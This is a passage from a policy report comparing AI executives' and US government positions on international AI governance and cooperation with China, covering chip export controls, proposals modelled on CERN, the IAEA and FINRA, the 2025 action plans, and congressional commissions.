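Amodei presents chip controls partly as a way to buy time, but he also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which may make the controls look more hostile. He raises the possibility that autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably suspect that safety talks were part of a campaign against CCP rule. Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people and objects to authoritarian power, but this is unlikely to reassure CCP leaders.

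The magazine Current Affairs was somewhat unfair to call Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". He also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI, and wants legal limits on both. But those limits would take time to pass, while Anthropic was already supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies.

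Another objection is that controls make safety talks harder. Amodei did not consider whether they contributed to China's lack of interest in the earlier talks. Still, the Biden administration got modest cooperation from China despite its controls, and dialogue between experts, which is all that Anthropic proposed in May 2026, should also be possible with controls in place. A more ambitious agreement might not be, especially as Amodei's position rules out offering chips in exchange for safety commitments. The idea of such a trade became relevant in the Trump–Xi talks of 2026.

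The coalition's most serious weakness is that it leaves out a country whose AI could do the same harm as its members' systems. Clark provided evidence of this. The updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 on tests related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, compared with more than 80 for Claude Sonnet 4. But when Anthropic asked 24 biological weapons questions that experts had rated as concerning, R1 refused only four, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13.

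These results suggest that R1 was mostly less dangerous because it knew less, and that this protection disappears as Chinese models improve. On the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponisation, R1 already did better than the newest Claude models. Chip controls can delay the improvement, but the coalition's rules would not bind a Chinese developer, and anyone in a member country could download an open-weight Chinese model. Amodei has two partial answers, both forms of cooperation with China outside the coalition: an agreement on biological weapons and the hope that Chinese companies will copy published safety methods.

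Finally, Anthropic stands to gain commercially. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as "a positioning statement" for the company. Chip controls hamper Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. Chhabra proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI among allies and said a "natural outcome" would be a stronger preference for American models. If Congress made every American developer turn away Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic's rivals would have to bear a cost that only Anthropic had borne so far.

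Anthropic replies that it gave up revenue by banning those customers, though Chhabra did not say how much. Its proposal for mandatory testing would also apply to its own models. People who don't sell AI models, including Sullivan, who helped design the controls, have defended them for similar reasons. Commercial interest could easily explain Anthropic's support for chip controls, but not its support for talks with China, from which it has little obvious way to profit.

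## Demis Hassabis's proposals for international cooperation

Demis Hassabis called for international institutions to manage AI before the Bletchley summit, a year before Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He ran DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The institutions he proposed would make little sense without China, but he has said less than Altman or Amodei about how China would take part.

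### Three institutions

Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that governments should build up oversight in steps. As OODA Loop quotes the interview, he wanted to start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, then create "a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps "one day" an equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things". Within weeks, governments at the Bletchley summit, including China's, took the first step by backing Yoshua Bengio's report on the science. In early 2025 Hassabis also proposed a political body, a kind of "technical UN" in which many countries would have a say in how people use the most powerful systems.

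CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and each has one vote on CERN's council. The founding convention, signed in 1953, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. China is not a member, but Chinese physicists work on the experiments. Politics still affects who can take part. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

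Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of CERN changed over time. In 2023 he proposed a centre for safety research, so Chinese and Western members would have shared alignment techniques. By 2024 he was recommending a CERN for the last few years of work on AGI itself. In January 2026 he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he had always dreamed of the world's best minds taking "the final steps" together, a remark quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* A centre that built AGI would have to pool research on capabilities as well as safety, which goes beyond any of the six kinds of cooperation.

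CERN's rule on publication would be dangerous at such a centre, because anyone could use published instructions for building AGI. AI companies also lack the financial reason physicists had to pool their money. Google and its main rivals can each pay for their own training runs, and they would give up a commercial advantage by joining. None of Hassabis's proposals commits Google to handing over its Gemini models.

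The IAEA compares what governments declare about their nuclear material with what its inspectors find through visits, cameras, seals and samples, and it can report breaches to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Hassabis wanted his version of the agency to watch for unsafe AI projects and deal with them, which would require verified limits, so the IAEA model has the same weakness here as in Altman's proposal.

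He has said little about how the political body would reach decisions. In the UN General Assembly every state has a vote, but its resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China each have a veto. China has long wanted the UN to lead on AI, whereas the White House's Michael Kratsios said at the India summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kleinman and Wain, *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*). The political body is therefore probably the easiest part of Hassabis's plan for China to accept and the hardest for Washington.

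### From Wuzhen to DeepSeek

Hassabis worked with Chinese institutions long before presidents discussed AI. In May 2017 he took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, to Wuzhen in eastern China, where it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games. Google held the event with China's Go association and the provincial sports authorities, but Chinese censors blocked live video of the match inside the country. Two months later the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

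The match had nothing to do with safety, so it is weak evidence of Hassabis's views on safety cooperation. It does suggest how a joint centre might go wrong, since local officials welcomed the event while censors decided how much of it the public could see. Technical sharing had also begun without any agreement. DeepMind published AlphaGo's methods in 2016, and the Chinese company Tencent had its own strong Go program by the time of the match.

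In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, Hassabis said DeepSeek's model was probably the best work he had seen from China, but that it used known techniques and contained no new scientific advance. At Davos nearly a year later, he told Chang that the West's response had been "a massive overreaction". He thought DeepSeek's claims about how little computing power it needed were exaggerated, partly because it had relied on the outputs of Western models. This was an accusation of distillation, made a month before Anthropic published its own, but Hassabis gave no evidence and asked for no new restrictions.

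Hassabis's estimates of China's lag were fairly steady in early 2026. In January he said on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). Days later he told Chang that ByteDance was the most capable Chinese company and might be six months behind the frontier. In February, Kleinman and Wain report, he thought the West was "slightly" ahead and that China could catch up in "only a matter of months".

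The February version is a stronger claim, because a company can stay six months behind for years. It is also hard to reconcile with his view in January that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. The reporters may have conflated two ideas. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarised the CNBC interview, he did not see US chip controls as the main thing holding China back. If he is right, tighter controls would delay China less than Amodei expects.

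### Does he want China to take part?

Hassabis has argued that cooperation must be broad but has not said who should take part. At a London festival in June 2025, he said that AI crosses all borders, so "there has to be some sort of international cooperation", though he thought this looked "quite difficult", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). At Davos he told Chang that even if the whole West decided to pause, it would be no use unless the world agreed on some minimum standards.

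Hassabis came closest to naming China as a partner in a Davos session with Amodei. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he described geopolitical competition as "US and China primarily" and called for international cooperation or understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment", which he called "vitally needed". In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in April, he listed China and its laboratories among those who would shape the outcome, and again said he wanted more international coordination on safety.

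These statements imply that China must take part, since standards that left out one of the two main competitors would not meet his own criterion. But he did not say in any of them that China should have a seat on a particular body, or what it would have to do to get one.

He repeated the call for minimum standards at the India summit, where he warned of people misusing AI and of autonomous systems doing things their designers never intended, according to Telecomlive's *From India AI Summit stage, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis cautions everyone*. Standards for deployment address misuse better than loss of control, because a laboratory could lose control of a model it was using internally to build the next one, before deploying anything. The two governments could agree on basic precautions in a shared declaration, but common tests would require an exchange of testing methods, as Burnham's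 plan would.

### An American body first

In July 2026, weeks after he and other AI executives had met G7 leaders in France, Hassabis proposed a new body that the US government could set up alone. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for most of the new body, which could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

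Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body would test for dangerous hacking and biology skills and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. The rules could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin", whether open or closed. Hassabis hoped this would be a starting point for shared international standards, but the essay does not mention China.

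Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that independent experts would hold most of the watchdog's board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials before publishing the plan. He discussed it with Bessent and Kratsios, and compared the watchdog to the IAEA in conversations with his peers, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The comparison is generous, because unlike the IAEA, which answers to its member states, the watchdog would answer to the US government.

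ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* said it was unclear why China would heed an American standards body. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit its models. But if Moonshot published a model's weights in Beijing without submitting it, the US government could do little to stop people from downloading them. It could forbid American cloud companies to offer the model, but a business in Jakarta could still use it freely. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous abilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control.

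Hassabis also suggested "frontier" status as an incentive, calling it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". It might appeal to a Chinese company selling abroad. It would do less for the Chinese government, which, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), wants to take part as an equal when countries set the standards.

### Compared with Altman and Amodei

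| | Hassabis | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to China | Brief, usually as a competitor; none in the July 2026 essay | A source of talent in Beijing, a rival in Washington | Frequent, mostly as an authoritarian adversary |
| Chip controls | Does not ask for them in these statements | Suggested using chip supply to spread US standards in 2023 | A central demand |
| What to share with China | No particular test or technique | Advances in AGI safety, in his 2023 Beijing address | Published safety methods; benefits of AI, on conditions |
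| Main institution | CERN, IAEA and UN models, then a US standards body | An IAEA for AI, then a US-led forum | A coalition of democracies |

The difference in emphasis between Hassabis and Amodei was clear at Davos, where they spoke to the same audience. Both would have liked AI to develop more slowly, which Hassabis said would take coordination. Amodei returned to chip controls, which he said would leave only a competition among companies that could settle matters between themselves. Hassabis mentioned China once and did not discuss chips.

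Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, concluded that international cooperation may be near the centre of Hassabis's thinking, while "western hegemony over China" is near the centre of Amodei's. Wright conceded that it was easy for Hassabis to support a pause that nobody expected his competitors to join.

Hassabis's position differs from Altman's and Amodei's, but the difference can be overstated. In February 2025, Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote in a company blog post that "democracies should lead in AI development", a statement with which Altman and Amodei would probably agree. At the same time, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

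Google's business may also help explain why he does not campaign for chip controls. The company rents out computing power around the world, and in March 2025 it told the White House that one set of Biden-era chip rules put too great a burden on American cloud providers. Those rules covered many countries besides China, so this is only weak evidence about his motives. His view that chips are not China's main difficulty would be enough to explain why he does not campaign for controls.

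### Members, inspectors and secrets

Hassabis's international proposals leave open three questions that any international body for AI has to settle: who belongs to it, who does the checking and what developers must disclose. At the Paris summit, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI had "to be international", but he had no specific plan for achieving this and took the poor record of cooperation on climate change as a bad sign.

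In his 2026 framework, Hassabis specifies who would check AI models and what they would see, but only because he made the body American. Disclosure would require a Chinese company to give an unreleased model to testers who work with the US National Laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Google would presumably refuse a similar request from Beijing. Each country could test its own models instead, but each would then have to trust the other's results, and Hassabis has not said how that trust could be established.

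In Hassabis's defence, governments decide who joins an international body, and they might simply have rejected a list of members published by an executive. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the United States and China put national advantage first, which made coordination close to impossible, and advised states and companies to prepare to act together after an AI crisis. If that is right, a working American testing body would at least give negotiators something to copy when the crisis came. But China is building its own organisation, so waiting until then could leave negotiators with two sets of standards to reconcile.

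On 1 December 2026, Hassabis endorsed Andy Burnham's position on AI and called regulation and governance "very important", according to the Chinese technology news report *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (IT之家, 2026).

He also told Chang at Davos that if governments fail to agree, the leading laboratories could cooperate directly on safety and security, as Google DeepMind already did with Anthropic. He thought Musk and Altman might join in. This would need no treaty and could start quickly. But he did not name a Chinese laboratory as a possible partner, although he had just said that ByteDance might be only six months behind.

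## The Trump administration's turn from safety to dominance in 2025

When Altman and Hassabis proposed US-led AI bodies in 2026, they had to persuade an administration that had spent its first year opposing international oversight of AI. In 2025, Donald Trump's officials replaced Biden's AI policy with one of "dominance", refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and told the UN Security Council that they rejected global governance of AI. But they let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China, and Trump promised an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

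### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Revoking it did not cancel any cooperation with China, because the Geneva talks and the Lima statement did not depend on it.

Trump signed a short replacement order three days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this policy. It does not mention China, and the word "safe" appears only where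 it cites the title of Biden's order.

The dates don't fit the idea that the repeal was a response to DeepSeek. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, a week before Nvidia's shares fell.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told world leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and repeated his earlier suspicion that established companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves.

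Without naming China, Vance warned of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He compared their technology to the cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment they had exported before, and said that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". *Vance stakes claim to US leadership in AI* (Garver, 2025) reports that China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to share Chinese discoveries at the same summit.

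Vance mainly warned against relying on Chinese technology. A government can refuse Chinese network equipment and still discuss AI accidents with China, as Britain did at Bletchley, but Vance showed no interest in such a discussion.

The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's statement. The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift over AI between a hands-off United States, a stricter Europe and a China expanding through state-backed companies. But Vance was closer to Europe on regulation than that suggests. Garver notes that French President Emmanuel Macron and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen both wanted to lighten the regulatory burden on European AI companies.

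### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but he also gave it the task of resisting foreign rules that would burden American companies. It tested DeepSeek's models later that year.

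A month later the White House gave CAISI more duties in its AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The centre would work with developers to test their frontier models for national security risks, and would examine Chinese models for backdoors, censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

The plan includes more safety research than Vance's speech suggested. It acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The White House presented this as a way to make AI dependable enough for defence and other work where lives are at stake. Biden's officials might have justified the same research differently, but the results would be equally useful for preventing a loss of control.

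### Two action plans in one week

The White House published its plan on 23 July. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its own, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Use US influence in them to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence" | Make the UN the "main channel" |
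| Technical standards | Spread American standards by exporting American AI | Agree standards through international organisations |
| Safety testing | Test American models for weapons risks and Chinese ones for backdoors and censorship | Build a testing system and recognise one another's safety assessments |
| Incidents | Prepare American response teams and share warnings within the United States | Share information on safety risks and develop emergency responses |
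| Open models | Support American ones | Build open-source communities across borders |
| Trade in technology | Enforce and extend export controls | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |

The American plan mentions China most directly under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It says that the UN, the G7, the G20 and other organisations have too often promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'", or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But it recommends that American diplomats argue their case inside these bodies and does not call for leaving them.

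Just Security observes that China's plan does not name the United States or any other country. Its line about technology barriers is plainly aimed at export controls, though. The plan sounds much more cooperative than the American one, but it commits China to very little and has no deadlines, limits or penalties. Its most concrete safety proposal, that countries recognise one another's assessments, appears in a passage about helping developing countries, so it may not have been an offer to the United States.

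The two governments agreed on more than their language suggests. Both wanted to test models, prepare for AI incidents and encourage open-source development. The White House also wrote that the risks in American frontier models were probably "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. If so, a danger that CAISI finds in an American model may appear in a Chinese one within months. The White House used this only as a reason to test models at home, though it could also be a reason to warn China.

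### Kratsios at the Security Council

At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September, Yoshua Bengio asked for better verification technology. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI. He also said that major countries should take a "prudent and responsible approach" to military AI, which was much the same wording the US and Chinese governments had used after Biden and Xi met in Lima.

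Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke next and said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations transcript. He listed "so-called existential risk" among several ideological fixations that he said endangered progress. But he acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and be destabilising, the sort of problem Biden's officials had wanted to discuss with China.

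Other officials repeated the message more bluntly online. Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as writing that one world government with centralised control of AI "= tyranny".

CSIS found that the United States was alone in opposing the UN's efforts, and that Kratsios had gone further than the administration did in Paris, where officials declined to sign a text but did not reject global governance outright. His position also departed from policy in Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The July plan still included working through international organisations, but by September, in CSIS's reading, Kratsios wanted to minimise their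 role.

### Chips for China

The Action Plan describes denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. It recommends closing gaps in export controls and using tariffs, if necessary, to make allies adopt similar ones. But nine days before the plan was published, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling a restricted AI chip to China.

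The chip was the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision in July. In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, this time with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has more than six times the H20's raw computing power, but Nvidia's newest and faster chips remained off limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department formalised the change by agreeing to consider H200 licences case by case.

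David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lutnick and Bessent linked H20 sales to trade talks in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

The administration was therefore willing to bargain with chips, but it asked for minerals and money, and no official publicly sought a safety commitment. Sheehan might not regret that, because he expects a government that treats safety work as a concession to do it half-heartedly, but someone who considers chips the best American leverage over China would see a wasted opportunity.

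On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American calls for chips that report their location. A week earlier, the Action Plan had suggested exploring this feature to catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. Verifying limits on AI would probably require similar checks on chips, and China is unlikely to trust checks that the United States designs alone.

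### An AI system to enforce the ban on biological weapons

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ..." (quoted in Transformer). He said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role".

The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created some. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* calls the speech an apparent reversal after more than two decades of American opposition, though its title suggests the speech had little substance. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Trump gave no details.

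Some specialists were more encouraged. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said that raising the danger of biological weapons at the level of heads of state was "a welcome and timely move". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the convention's members to spend less time analysing the details and use the political opening.

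AI could plausibly help by searching trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, so someone would still have to visit a suspicious site. Other countries would also have to trust a system the United States had pioneered. China might still have been interested, because it had long called for binding verification under the convention and blamed the United States for blocking it.

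Trump's offer and Kratsios's speech can be reconciled, because Trump wanted to use AI to enforce a weapons treaty, whereas Kratsios was refusing to let international bodies control AI. That October, American diplomats took both positions in the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). They called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

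### Do safety rules slow the leader?

A country that regulates its own companies while its rival does not may lose both its lead and useful products. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy. He did not want people to abandon AI for decades before it could provide abundance, as he believed they had done with nuclear power.

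This is a reasonable case against strict rules that the United States adopts alone, but a much weaker one against rules that also bind China, since these would slow both countries. The administration could reply that China would cheat, but Kratsios objected to global governance in principle and did not say that better verification would change his mind.

The nuclear comparison also supports the case for safety. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power, and a serious AI accident might have a similar effect. Kratsios himself named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI use in the United States, and said that earning trust required policies to protect the public.

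### Do international bodies give China influence?

The administration had grounds for this concern. CSIS writes that China sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership, and that China has invested heavily in technical standards bodies, with mixed results. Rules that need broad consensus would also reduce American influence, because the United States has a far larger share of the AI industry than of the votes.

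Critics reply that American absence gives China more influence. CSIS warned of a leadership vacuum that China seemed ready to fill, and Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might be left out of agreements on handling AI disasters. After Vance's speech, Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia told Garver that American AI research would suffer if it lost touch with international discussions.

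The United States' absence matters more in some international bodies than in others. As CSIS concedes, a UN dialogue without the leading AI power has little near-term relevance, so the United States can keep the dialogue weak by staying away. The United States has less control over technical standards, because American companies must meet them wherever another government adopts them. Neither argument applies to direct talks with China, because there is no third party for China to win over.

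### Does spreading American technology set the standards?

The White House's *AI Action Plan* page states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards." The administration planned to export complete packages of chips, models and software to countries that joined its alliance. Kratsios said in India that a billion people already used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States.

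He also promised that the United States would work with local technology "rather than imposing global standards", which is hard to reconcile with the White House page. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) suggests that the difference matters to buyers because countries worried about their sovereignty may prefer a Chinese open-weight model that they can run and modify themselves to a contract with an American provider.

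Popular products spread technical standards more readily than safety standards. For example, a company in Nairobi can use American chips to run a DeepSeek model with weak safeguards. Exports also have the least effect in China, where safety cooperation matters most, because the leading American developers do not offer their models there. The chip sales that Sacks defends extend the export strategy to China, but they require giving up part of the policy of denying chips to adversaries.

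### What remained possible at the end of 2025

Official dialogue was the easiest kind of cooperation to revive. Vance and Kratsios had attacked regulation and international bodies, but neither had ruled out talks between the US and Chinese governments. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China's summary of the meeting listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation. Incident notification was also possible, since each government had proposed preparing for AI emergencies, though neither had proposed a direct line of communication between them.

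Despite its refusal in Paris, the United States was willing to endorse a shared declaration if the content suited it. In February 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that countries should not join "purely symbolic" international efforts, yet the United States backed the summit's declaration along with China.

The administration treated Chinese models as something to investigate, so an exchange of testing methods with China looked unlikely. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, still described coordination on security threats as work for allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Alignment techniques could reach China only if American researchers published them. The Action Plan encouraged open models, which makes some publication likely, but it also called for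 protecting basic research from "strategic adversaries".

Verified limits on AI had no support in the administration. Trump's biological weapons proposal came closest, but it would have restricted laboratory work with pathogens and not any AI system.

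## The US Congress and its advisory commissions

In March 2021, a commission created by Congress advised the United States to compete hard with China in AI and also to talk to it. Congress has since acted on some of the advice about competition but has left talks with China mostly to presidents. Four years after the commission gave its advice, the Trump administration came out against international control of AI.

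### A commission that wanted both

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, in its defence act for 2019. Under its charter, quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission had to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage", so it was bound to write mainly about competition. In its 756-page final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. It also advised Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan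 to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China.

NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* makes the case for diplomacy. The commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press China and Russia to say the same. It also proposed a regular dialogue with China on how AI might destabilise a crisis, like the one Washington already had with Moscow. China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade, but its experts had recently been active in Track II talks on military AI, which the commission took as a possible sign of official interest. The commission also asked the defence and energy departments to look for ways to verify limits on AI weapons without exposing how the weapons work.

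The commission admitted that nobody could verify a nuclear pledge, but thought the pledge could still be stabilising. It reasoned that a country confident of its rivals' restraint would have less incentive to build a risky automated system itself. The commission called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning better fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and the danger is that one of them doubts the other. A pledge can help there even without inspectors, provided that each side believes the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can enforce achieves very little.

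The commission was much less trusting about conventional weapons. Its draft report said that Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban on autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones", according to Information Age, and the final report opposed a global ban. The commission's nuclear and conventional positions are consistent if an army gains from autonomous weapons whatever its enemy does, but gains nothing by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The commission also thought that AI should assist with nuclear early warning, for example by checking one sensor's alarm against data from other sensors. American advisers therefore had their own reasons to want a pledge that left room for AI in early warning, as the Lima statement later did.

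The nuclear pledge became US policy in 2022, and China joined it in Lima in 2024. Five weeks after Lima, in the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording does not mention carrying out an order. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023 by three Democrats and the Republican Ken Buck, that would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

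### From a race for AGI to renting out chips

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a permanent body that reports to Congress every year. Commissioner Mike Kuiken says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created it while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor both China and the executive branch. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

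On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the USCC made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk reports that the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. Axios (2025) interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver about the idea the following February and noted broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

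NSCAI had also wanted the United States to win, but it had asked what could go wrong if both countries deployed unsafe systems. A crash programme could coexist with a declaration or a hotline, but hardly with verified limits on the system it was meant to build. Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was running such a race. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because its scientists were racing a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, an openly declared American programme would also give China a reason to attack it.

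A year later the commission turned to chips. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls on Congress to require tracking technology in export-controlled advanced chips. It also recommends replacing the "presumption of denial" for some sensitive exports to China with a "policy of denial", which leaves officials less room for exceptions.

Its most original proposal was to rent advanced chips to Chinese customers instead of selling them. Customers could use chips above a certain power only through the cloud, and providers would have to verify their identities and report suspicious activity. Because a provider can cut off a customer, this would give the United States influence over Chinese AI development that it loses once a chip has been shipped. Only the United States would do the monitoring, so the arrangement would not amount to an agreement on verified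 limits. Chinese companies would also have a strong incentive to move sensitive work to domestic chips.

None of the public recommendations from 2025 proposes AI talks with China, although one recommendation on technology competition is classified. The list mentions arms control for autonomous weapons, but as something for the State Department to coordinate with allies.

USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on what it calls China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's 30 recommendations include independent security assessments and time-limited authorisation for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not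 use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

Like the US government's tests of DeepSeek, the assessments would need no help from China. They could reveal dangers that matter to Chinese users too, such as an agent that is easily hijacked, and American officials would then have to decide whether to tell the developer.

### The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party

The House of Representatives set up its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023. The committee cannot send bills to the full House, so its influence comes from investigations, hearings and publicity.

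In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called the company a profound threat to American security. The report found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China and that the company used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of which it might have obtained in breach of export controls. It also found that the app's answers followed Communist Party censorship, which users can check by asking about Taiwan. The report concluded that DeepSeek had very likely copied American models through distillation, relying partly on evidence from OpenAI that outsiders could not check.

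The committee returned to Chinese models on 20 November 2026 in a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The chairmen compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, then took years and billions of dollars to remove. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at a similar price. The examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

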